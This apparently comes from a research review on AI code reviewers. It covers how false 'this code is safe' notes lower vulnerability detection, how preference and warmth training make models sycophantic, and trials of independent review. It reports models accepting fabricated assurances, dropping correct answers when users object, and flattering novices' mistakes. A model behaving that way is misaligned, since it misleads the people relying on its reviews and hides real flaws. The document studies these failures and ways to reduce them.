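Most of the models tested are old. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were among the newest in the two vulnerability studies, and neither study tested Anthropic's later Opus 5.5. Alexopoulos and colleagues' results suggest that false assurances affect stronger models less, since Opus 4.5 lost 7 points while GPT-4o-mini lost 94. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than Opus 4.5, still lost 12 points when told that an analysis had marked the code safe.

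## Experiments on false assurances that code is safe

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested specific claims about code, such as a note that a certain line limits an array index. A model can tell whether such a claim is true by reading the function, whereas the cues in the previous section were mostly credentials or overall verdicts, which pointed to no particular line. When given false notes that a safety check was present, several models missed vulnerabilities that they reported when the notes were true. False notes that a check was missing made no model significantly less accurate, and some models improved.

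### What a static analyser reports

A static analyser checks code without running it by applying fixed rules about how data moves through a program. For example, it can follow a visitor's input to a line where that input could do damage. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) explains that this takes few resources, gives the same answer every time and covers paths that no test exercises.

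Analysers also make mistakes. Many assume the program could take any path through the code, so they warn about some paths it can never take. *ZeroFalse* (2025) gives an example in which a program always takes a harmless value from a list, but the analyser can still raise an alarm. An analyser can also make the opposite mistake and report a protection that doesn't exist.

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser for C and C++ so they would know which notes were true. It lists the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array or freeing memory, and attaches two kinds of note to them. A "holds here" note gives a condition that the code guarantees on every path to the operation. A "concern" note names a protection that the function lacks. The analyser examines one function at a time, so it can't detect checks already made elsewhere in the program.

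### One function with two false notes

This invented function looks up a price:

```
1  int get_price(int id) {
2      static const int prices[100] = { /* ... */ };
3      if (id > 99)
4          return -1;
5      return prices[id];
6  }
```

The array has 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99. Line 3 rejects an `id` that is too large but allows a negative one, which makes the program read memory before the array. Changing line 3 to `if (id < 0 || id > 99)` fixes this.

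A false assurance about the vulnerable version might read "holds here: id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 4)". Line 4 contains only `return -1;`, so reading it would show that the note is wrong, but a reviewer who believes the note has no reason to check. In Liu and Gao's experiment, models often repeated such notes as fact and moved on to other operations.

A false alarm about the fixed version might read "concern: nothing ensures id >= 0 before this access (line 5)". To assess it, a reviewer goes to line 5, searches backwards for a check on `id`, and finds one on line 3. The reviewer then knows that the alarm is wrong and the access is safe, so a false alarm can lead to a correct verdict.

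The false alarm is easier to disprove than the false assurance, because a reviewer only has to find one line that makes the check rather than establish that no line does. However, the false assurances in the experiment cited a particular line, which made them easier to catch than a vague claim would have been.

### The six conditions

Liu and Gao used 916 vulnerable and patched pairs from PrimeVul, divided into four sets with no pair in common. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. The main set had 187 pairs, or 374 functions of at most 150 lines each. Only the notes beside the code changed:

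| Notes in the prompt | Functions in the main set |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| Every note the analyser produced, all true | 374 |
| True notes about operations near the security fix | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances that a missing check was present (vulnerable versions only) | 83 |
| False alarms that a check was missing (patched versions only) | 97 |

The researchers used the security fix to choose the relevant notes, but the models never saw it.

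The main comparisons are between each false note and true notes about the same operations in the same function. Any note about `prices[id]`, true or false, directs the model to the line that matters. A comparison between a false note and no note would have been harder to interpret, because only one prompt would have contained that hint.

### True notes, false assurances and false alarms

True notes barely improved accuracy. Showing every note raised it by two percentage points in both configurations that received them, with confidence intervals from slightly below zero to about seven points. For deepseek-chat, notes limited to the relevant operations raised accuracy by six points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Notes about other operations made no difference.

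False notes had a larger effect, which depended on their direction. The table covers the first four configurations:

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected: true notes → false assurance | Patched functions cleared: true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
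| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

Only the two changes for deepseek-chat and the improvement for deepseek-flash are statistically significant. With the false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with the true notes, and found one that it had missed. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro is larger but was measured on only 29 functions.

Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered the detection rates of four of them, by 19 percentage points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the eleven configurations.

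The 19-point figure is the top of the range. On a later test set of 300 pairs, deepseek-chat lost 6 points, which was not significant, while qwen-plus, which had lost almost nothing on the main set, lost 11. When the researchers combined all of each model's test sets, the two models each lost about 8 points. They chose this analysis only after seeing the results, but it is probably a better guide to the usual size of the effect for these two models.

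### Measuring the asymmetry

Because some models already flag nearly every function, accuracy alone can hide the effect of a false note. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

assurance shift = share judged safe with false assurances − share judged safe with true notes

alarm shift = share judged vulnerable with false alarms − share judged vulnerable with true notes

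asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Suppose false assurances raise the share of vulnerable functions that a model labels safe from 20% to 30%. The assurance shift is then +0.10. If false alarms lower the share of patched functions that it labels vulnerable from 40% to 35%, the alarm shift is −0.05, and the asymmetry is +0.15.

Across the seven new models, the mean assurance shift was +0.11 and the mean alarm shift was −0.06. The mean asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.10 to +0.24. The asymmetry was positive for every model except kimi-k2.6, which flagged most functions whatever the notes contained.

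The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so before running the other seven they wrote down the hypothesis and the analysis and recorded digital fingerprints of the files. No outside party verified the date, but this is still much better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards.

### Whether the models checked the notes

The models' written answers fit the explanation that models look into alarms but accept assurances. Judging by phrases that dispute a note, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances, while kimi-k3 disputed 61% and 24%. This method misses some disputes, but there is no obvious reason it would miss more of one kind than the other.

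Qwen-plus was the exception among the first four configurations, disputing 45% of false assurances and 36% of false alarms. It reached the right verdict in 35 of the 37 answers in which it disputed a false assurance. This doesn't prove that checking the note produced the right verdict, since the model may have disputed notes mainly in functions it would have judged correctly anyway.

To test whether the models could recognise false assurances, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes in a separate request and asked it only to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, but only 2% of the true assurances. So the model could usually recognise a false assurance, but in the audits it often didn't check.

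Difficulty still explains some of the gap. A function could have several false notes, and the model refuted all of them in 48 of the 57 patched functions but only 36 of the 57 matching vulnerable ones.

In the same test, deepseek-chat refuted 45% of the analyser's true concerns when asked to check them. Some of its success against false alarms may therefore come from a general readiness to dismiss alarms rather than careful checking. This readiness helps when a function has been patched, but it could cause the model to miss a real vulnerability.

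### Attempts to reduce the effect

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes to deepseek-chat. The table gives the change in its detection rate when the notes contained false assurances, compared with the plain presentation:

| Presentation | Where tested | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Main set | +11, not significant |
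| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | Main set | +18 |
| Same | 192 new pairs | +8, not significant |
| Delete all the assurances | Main set | No effect |
| Print the source line that each note cites | Main set | No effect |
| Ask for a verdict before showing the notes, then again afterwards | Development set | +5 |
| Check each claim in a separate call and remove the refuted ones | Development set | +6 |
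| Check each claim in a separate call and list the refuted ones | Development set | +13 |
| Combine the early verdict with the list of refuted claims | Development set | +6 |
| Check each claim in a separate call and list the refuted ones | 300 new pairs | +12 |

Rewording the assurances seemed very effective on the main set, but most of the gain disappeared on new code. The researchers had picked the best of four presentations and measured it on the same functions they had used to pick it, which favours a presentation that did well by chance. They then compared further ideas on a development set and tested only the best one on 300 unseen pairs.

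Printing the cited line had no effect, even though it put the contradiction in the prompt. In the price example, the note would have read that line 4 checks `id >= 0`, followed by the text of line 4, `return -1;`.

The best-performing method makes two calls. The first asks the model to mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and to quote the line that decides it. The second asks for the audit, with the refuted claims listed separately under a heading stating that the code contradicts them. On the 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat's detection rate with false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with true notes didn't change. The number of answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 of 141.

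For qwen-plus, the same method raised detection from 78% to 84%, but with true notes, detection fell by 5 points. Neither change was significant. The method may lower detection for some models when the notes are true, possibly because the checking step wrongly rejects true concerns.

Instructions also had limited effects in other experiments with tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) falsified the output of web searches, code execution and other tools. Across six models, a prompt to verify conflicting results lowered the share of false results in the final answers from 75% to 70% for searches and from 40% to 30% for code execution.

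### Whether this is deference

Liu and Gao's experiment comes close to showing deference, but their main comparison removes a correct warning at the same time as it adds a false assurance. The true notes on a vulnerable function include a concern that names the missing protection. In the false-assurance condition, a fabricated guarantee replaces that concern.

Losing the warning could explain a good part of the drop. For deepseek-chat, relevant true notes raised detection by 6 points over no notes, and replacing them with false assurances lowered it by 11 points. The comparison is rough because these figures come from partly different functions and the 6-point gain wasn't significant.

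Two results from the attempted remedies also fit this explanation. If the false assurances alone were causing the misses, deleting them should have restored detection. It did not, though this may be because an operation listed without any concern also looks safe. Listing the refuted claims helped more than removing them. Saying that the code contradicts the claim "id >= 0 is checked" amounts to warning that the check is missing, which restores the information the model had lost.

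Deference is probably still part of the cause. The models cited the false assurances as reasons in their answers, and deepseek-chat could refute most of those assurances when asked. Testing the same vulnerable functions with false assurances and with no notes would give a more accurate estimate of how many misses the assurances cause.

A general change in willingness to flag code doesn't explain the results well. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* found that unspecific cues such as "marked SAFE" raise or lower detection and false alarms together. If the analyser's notes worked the same way, a false warning would have made models flag more patched functions. Most models flagged fewer, including deepseek-chat, which could have flagged many more because it cleared 67% of them when the notes were true.

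That argument is stronger for alarms than for assurances. False assurances appeared only on vulnerable functions, so the experiment measured the drop in detection but not the false positive rate. A list of guarantees might make a model less likely to flag any function, safe or vulnerable, which would lower detection even if the model relied on no particular note.

### Automation bias in people

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias, in settings such as aviation, leads people to overlook problems that a system did not flag (omission errors) and to follow its wrong advice (commission errors).

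Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 medical students using a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario contained one dangerous prescription. Without computer alerts, the students missed it in 49% of scenarios. When the system gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, they missed the danger in 78%. They also left out the safe drug in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% without alerts.

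A small pilot by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found a similar pattern in radiologists. The five radiologists in the analysis missed up to 33% of cancers when what they believed was an AI system wrongly labeled the cases "normal", compared with 3% without an AI result. They recommended unnecessary follow-up in up to 86% of cases when the result was a false "abnormal", compared with 51% without one.

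Research on automation has separate terms for these two kinds of trust. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* uses "compliance" for accepting an aid's report that something is there and "reliance" for accepting its report that nothing is there. The students and radiologists showed too much of both, but the models in Liu and Gao's study showed too much reliance and little compliance. Automation bias is therefore a good description of how models treat assurances but not alarms.

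The difference may be partly because a model can check an alarm about code by reading a few more lines, while a radiologist can't look up the answer in the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because the medical students had a drug reference one click away and still followed most of the false alerts. Liu and Gao also suggest that models trained to agree with users accept statements that reduce their own work, or that a prompt about security makes alarms more noticeable, but their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

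It is also unclear whether stronger models will resist false assurances better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which expertise only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions, which lowered the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 80% to 20% and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports that stronger AI agents adopted a prediction tool's output more completely than weaker ones did, but Yang, Song and colleagues found that larger models were generally less likely to adopt false output. In Liu and Gao's study, kimi-k3 lost 19 points to false assurances. Kimi-k2.6 was hardly affected, but only because it called most functions vulnerable, including 78% of the patched ones.

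### From analyser notes to real code review

Liu and Gao have submitted their preprint to a journal, but it has not yet passed peer review. The models audited single C and C++ functions and couldn't open other files. Nine of the eleven configurations ran without extended reasoning, and the other two used a low setting. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but experiments by Yang, Song and colleagues suggest that false tool output can mislead those companies' models too. In those experiments, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 each repeated false search results about half the time.

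The notes came from a purpose-built analyser, and the prompt described its analysis as exact for the function's own code, so a model that accepted the notes was partly following that description. A commercial analyser makes different mistakes, and some would be harder to disprove by reading only the function.

An assurance might also have a different effect when it comes from a developer. Yang, Song and colleagues compared false information from a tool with the same information from the user. For search results, the source made little difference. For calculations, models repeated 40% of the false results from a tool but only 2% of those from the user, although other details of the setup also changed.

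Liu and Gao cite two studies with mixed results on whether misleading code comments affect AI detection of vulnerabilities. In one, ALIBI, false safety claims in comments helped vulnerable code get past AI detectors. In the other, misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in 100 samples. Separating the code from comments the model couldn't verify worked better in ALIBI than telling the model to distrust them. Trials of independent review extend this separation to the whole review by starting a fresh session without the author's explanations.

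## Evidence on training models to be agreeable

Preference training teaches a language model to give answers that people, or other models, rate highly. It can make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, but the experiments that show this used general-knowledge questions, not code. The evidence that it makes AI reviewers miss vulnerabilities is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite.

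### How preference training can reward agreement

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and after that on comparisons between answers.

In the classic version of that last stage, human raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

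P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. If raters choose A 60% of the time, A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model's score reflects what raters chose, whatever their reasons. If they slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then changes the model's answers. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

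Suppose a developer says that a database query is safe when it isn't, and before training the model agrees in 30% of its answers. Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, so each agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher. With the training strength β at 1, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 39%. With β at 5, it rises to 76%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time before training, a β of 5 would raise that to about 7%. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often, mainly on questions where its answers were already mixed. In code review, those would include the vulnerabilities it has most trouble recognising.

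Under the same formula, agreement falls if raters prefer responses that correct the developer. To find out which preference is more common, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so correction scored higher on most of them.

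They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely to agree on the others.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't trained a model this way. For code review, someone would first have to find out which of the developers' safety claims were false.

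They also conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt, because they may believe the mistake in it. If so, a code review product trained on developers' reactions to reviews of their own code would be especially likely to become agreeable.

### What raters and users preferred

In the best-known study of raters, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed human preference data from Anthropic and found that people were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), training against models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. The models of that time are long out of date, but the finding explains why many researchers blame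 preference training for sycophancy.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's early assessment, and because several changes were made at once, it can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

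The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI later said it would add one. In another post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

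### The same models before and after training

OpenAI's account can't show how much each stage of training contributed. Some developers of open models publish a copy of the model after each stage, which lets researchers measure each stage's effect directly.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did this for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly, then objected to each answer in eleven ways, some more forceful than others. They also repeated the preference stage with different data:

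| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Correct answers the model gave up |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| OLMo 3's own preference data | 32% |
| Only pairs that favour a large Qwen model's answer over a small one's | 35% |
| The same pairs with the preference reversed | 0.6% |

No human rater compared the answers in these pairs. The large Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo seems to have learned this difference from their answers to unrelated prompts. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples made little difference. Developers therefore can't rely on finding and deleting the examples that teach a model to agree.

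Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Blank and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, another open model, which gave way slightly less often after its official preference stage. When they retrained it on pairs that favoured the large Qwen model, it gave way more than twice as often as before the preference stage.

All of these tests involve an objection to an answer the model has already given. An assurance in a pull request description is different, because the model reads it before it has reached a verdict. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested both situations on 13 versions of models from five families. They also measured how certain the model was:

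gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and a wrong alternative 10%. The gap, measured as the natural logarithm of their ratio, is about 2.1. A suggestion that reduces this gap by 1.5 doesn't change the model's answer, but the same reduction would change the answer of a model that started with a gap of 1. A model can therefore look resistant to suggestions merely because it is more certain, whether or not it is right.

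Every base model already moved towards the suggestion when it came with the question. Base models also gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between suggestions for each model and data set, and the difference was in the same direction for the base and released versions in 196 of 200 cases. Later training strengthened the effect of credible sources in three of the model families and left it about the same in the Llama 3.1 family. Merely mentioning that an option was on the list had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it, so some of the movement wasn't due to trust.

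The models' tendency to back down when a user objected to their answer had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. The three base models the researchers could test mostly gave up 20% or fewer, even of their less certain answers. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

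The first result matters more for code review. The false assurances in the earlier experiments were part of the prompt, and Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a model would give them some weight even without preference training. A reviewer that backs down when the developer objects has already reported the vulnerability, so this isn't a miss in the sense used here, though the team may still merge the vulnerable code.

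The evidence on base models is mixed. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. In four of the five model families, the base model switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as often as the released version. In the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the base model switched about one and a half times as often as the released version. Gupta and colleagues conclude that later training largely creates this tendency to switch.

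However, their comparison counts switched answers rather than the share of initially correct answers that switched, so a base model that answered few questions correctly in this format would have had few answers to switch. Of the cues they compared, an explicit suggestion left the clearest trace in the base models' internal activity, which fits Yao and colleagues' result. Both teams used short multiple-choice answers, and neither let the models reason before answering.

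### Training a model to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed mainly the models' manner, whereas preference training changes many things about a model at once. They rewrote every AI reply in a set of real conversations between people and AI models to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. The set had 1,617 conversations, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They then fine-tuned five models on it, ranging from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o.

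The original and warm versions answered questions on medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap also depended on what the user added to the question:

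| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user states a false belief | 11 |
| The user states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points for the warm models, but the average was about 7 points on plain questions, where the user expressed no opinion. A false belief stated by the user added roughly 4 points, so most of the lost accuracy wasn't due to agreement with the user.

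Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one on the knowledge test, so the training hadn't damaged their abilities in general. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 7 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Telling two of the models to be warm in the system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning them to be warm.

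The warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. By contrast, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful answers, and examines whether this is due to how researchers build the training data. The side effects of warmth training may therefore depend on the data set.

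This is good evidence that training a model's manner can change the accuracy of its answers. But the training used example answers rather than preferences, and none of the four tasks involved code. Each question required one answer, whereas a code reviewer has to decide which problems to mention.

### Feedback on students' programs

The closest evidence on code comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that didn't exist.

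Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, but it also accepted the least valid feedback. Counting a rejection as a flag gives the values of d' and c in this table:

| Judge | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge exactly at the two typical limits | 96% | 25% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
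| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| All 14 judges, with four votes enough to reject | 95.5% | 30.9% | 1.20 | 1.10 |

By this calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely than a typical judge to reject feedback, but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

The last row shows what Jain and colleagues call a minority veto, which counts a piece of feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. A simple majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The veto rejected more, but still accepted over two thirds of it. The researchers chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so another team would need some labelled examples to choose its own.

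Jain and colleagues use "agreeableness bias" to name the gap between the two rates, not its cause. The judges were assessing another model's feedback, and no user had told them it was right. Leaning towards acceptance was also sensible, since 92.5% of the feedback was valid. A judge with a d' of about 1.1 would have made the fewest errors by accepting even more feedback than these judges did.

In many code review products, the bias would cause false alarms rather than missed vulnerabilities. The feedback mostly claimed that something was wrong with a program, so a judge that accepts too much of it lets false claims through. If such a judge checked a security reviewer's findings, it would rarely discard a real vulnerability. It would cause misses only if its task were to confirm that code was safe. Applying the veto to findings would remove more of them, so a team that wanted fewer misses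 would instead report a flaw whenever even a minority of reviewers saw it.

### Novices with an agreeable assistant

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied how a sycophantic assistant affects people who program with it. They asked 24 students new to machine learning to debug two programs, each with four planted mistakes. One of the mistakes was training on data with ten times as many examples of one class as of the other. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

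Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model first compared the student's messages with the known solutions and listed any misconceptions. The less sycophantic chatbot corrected them, while the other confirmed them. When the student had no misconceptions, the two were supposed to behave alike.

With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed more unhelpful advice and ended up with significantly worse programs. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them.

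The students' ratings point to a weakness in training on user feedback. If people can't tell that an assistant is agreeing with their mistakes, they won't rate it lower for doing so. The users who tried OpenAI's update before its release also liked it. Developers likewise wouldn't rate an AI reviewer lower for missing vulnerabilities that nobody noticed.

The experiment doesn't show that training causes missed vulnerabilities. Bo and colleagues created the sycophancy with prompts rather than training, the planted mistakes made the programs less accurate, not insecure, and the students asked for help with their own ideas instead of requesting a review. *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) warns that sycophantic models can spread buggy code, but it is a position paper with no measurements of its own. It calls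 for blind tests of how much sycophancy affects the models' output.

### Whether politeness causes missed vulnerabilities

There is good evidence that models give weight to false claims that code is safe, and that some kinds of preference training make models more likely to give up correct answers under pressure. But it has not been demonstrated that this training increases the weight they give to claims about code. Yao and colleagues' results make that uncertain, because base models already tended to trust a claim in the prompt, and training strengthened this tendency in only some model families.

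When given a neutral prompt, most of the models tested by Alexopoulos and colleagues flagged nearly every file, whether or not it had been patched. If politeness were the main cause of missed vulnerabilities, models should be reluctant to criticise code even when nobody has vouched for it. Agreeableness might explain the false alarms, because a request to look for vulnerabilities implies that the user expects some. But it can cause misses only when something in the prompt suggests that the code is safe.

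Politeness also doesn't explain well why models in the studies by Fahad and colleagues and by Liu and Gao accepted assurances attributed to a static analyser. Training might have taught the models to accept confident statements from any source, but that would be a broader effect than sycophancy.

A review can thank the author for a tidy change and still report that line 12 allows SQL injection, and a blunt review can leave the injection out. Ibrahim and colleagues' results show that training a model to sound friendlier can affect whether it withholds findings, so a vendor that trains its reviewer this way should measure its detection rate again. The results don't show that a friendly review is less complete. In a finished product, a strict reporting threshold can also remove a finding, whatever the model's tone.

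### An experiment that would settle the question

None of the before-and-after comparisons described here tested vulnerability detection, but Blank and colleagues' method would be a good basis for one that did. Researchers could copy an open model after supervised fine-tuning, leave one copy unchanged, and put the others through preference training on pairs that favoured either more or less agreeable models. The training data should contain no code reviews, so that the copies differ in agreeableness rather than in how much they have practised reviewing code.

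Each copy would then review the same vulnerable and patched functions, once with a neutral prompt and once with a developer's statement that the code is safe. The effect of training is the difference between two drops:

effect = (drop in detection caused by the statement, after training) − (the same drop before training)

Suppose the statement lowers the detection rate from 70% to 62% before preference training and from 72% to 50% afterwards. The drops are 8 and 22 points, so training added 14 points to the statement's effect. A test with only the neutral prompt would have shown a small improvement, from 70% to 72%.

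Results on the patched functions would show whether training had changed the model's ability to detect vulnerabilities or only its willingness to flag code. A third prompt that attributes the developer's claim to a static analyser would distinguish sycophancy from a general trust in confident statements. Recording the probability of each verdict, as Yao and colleagues did, would reveal any growing influence of the claim, even where the verdict stays the same.

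Reversing the preferences, as Blank and colleagues did, would be a poor comparison because it trains the model to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. The retrained model might then miss vulnerabilities because it had become less capable. Preference pairs built from the answers of two equally capable models, one more sycophantic than the other, would avoid this problem.

Researchers could test the effect of tone by rewriting a set of code reviews in a warm and a cold style, keeping every finding in both versions, and training a separate copy of the model on each. If the warm copy then reported fewer vulnerabilities than the cold one with a neutral prompt, politeness itself would be a cause of misses.

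The experiment would need a fairly large set of code. With the 435 pairs in PrimeVul's test set, chance could produce an apparent effect of about 9 points in either direction if the four detection rates were independent. Reusing the same functions throughout should reduce that margin, but separate training runs can also differ by chance, so the researchers should repeat each one. PrimeVul may also be too hard, because a model that is guessing has no correct verdicts to be talked out of.

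## Trials of independent review

A team that buys an AI reviewer usually can't change how the vendor trained it, but it can choose which model reviews the code and what that model sees. Independent review uses those choices to keep the reviewer away from the author's influence. There are four ways to do it:

| Kind of independence | What the reviewer goes without | Why it might reduce misses |
|---|---|---|
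| Fresh session | The conversation in which a model wrote the code | The model has no earlier reasoning to defend |
| Different model | The training and habits of the model that wrote the code | It may see flaws that the first model can't |
| Withheld explanations | The description, commit messages and comments | Nothing in the prompt vouches for the code |
| No earlier verdicts | The conclusions of other reviewers or tools | It has no verdict to follow |

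Withholding explanations has the clearest effect on vulnerability detection. A second model finds additional errors, though perhaps only because it is a better reviewer. There is little evidence that a fresh session alone helps. None of the four measures changes a product's reporting threshold, so the product will still discard findings whose confidence falls below it.

### Ten ways to review the same work

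Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, varied all four on the same material. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece, including a false fact, a contradiction and a missing function. The results concern finding errors in general, because none of the error types was specific to security and only a third of the pieces were code.

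Each of the ten review arrangements was run three times on all 30 pieces, for 900 sessions. A program compared the findings with the 150 planted errors. The table gives average precision, recall (the share of planted errors found) and F1, which combines the two. Song calculated F1 for each session before averaging.

| Reviewer | What it saw besides the piece | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
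| GPT-5.4 | The original request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nothing | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | Nothing | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The original request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
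| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The original request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | The original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
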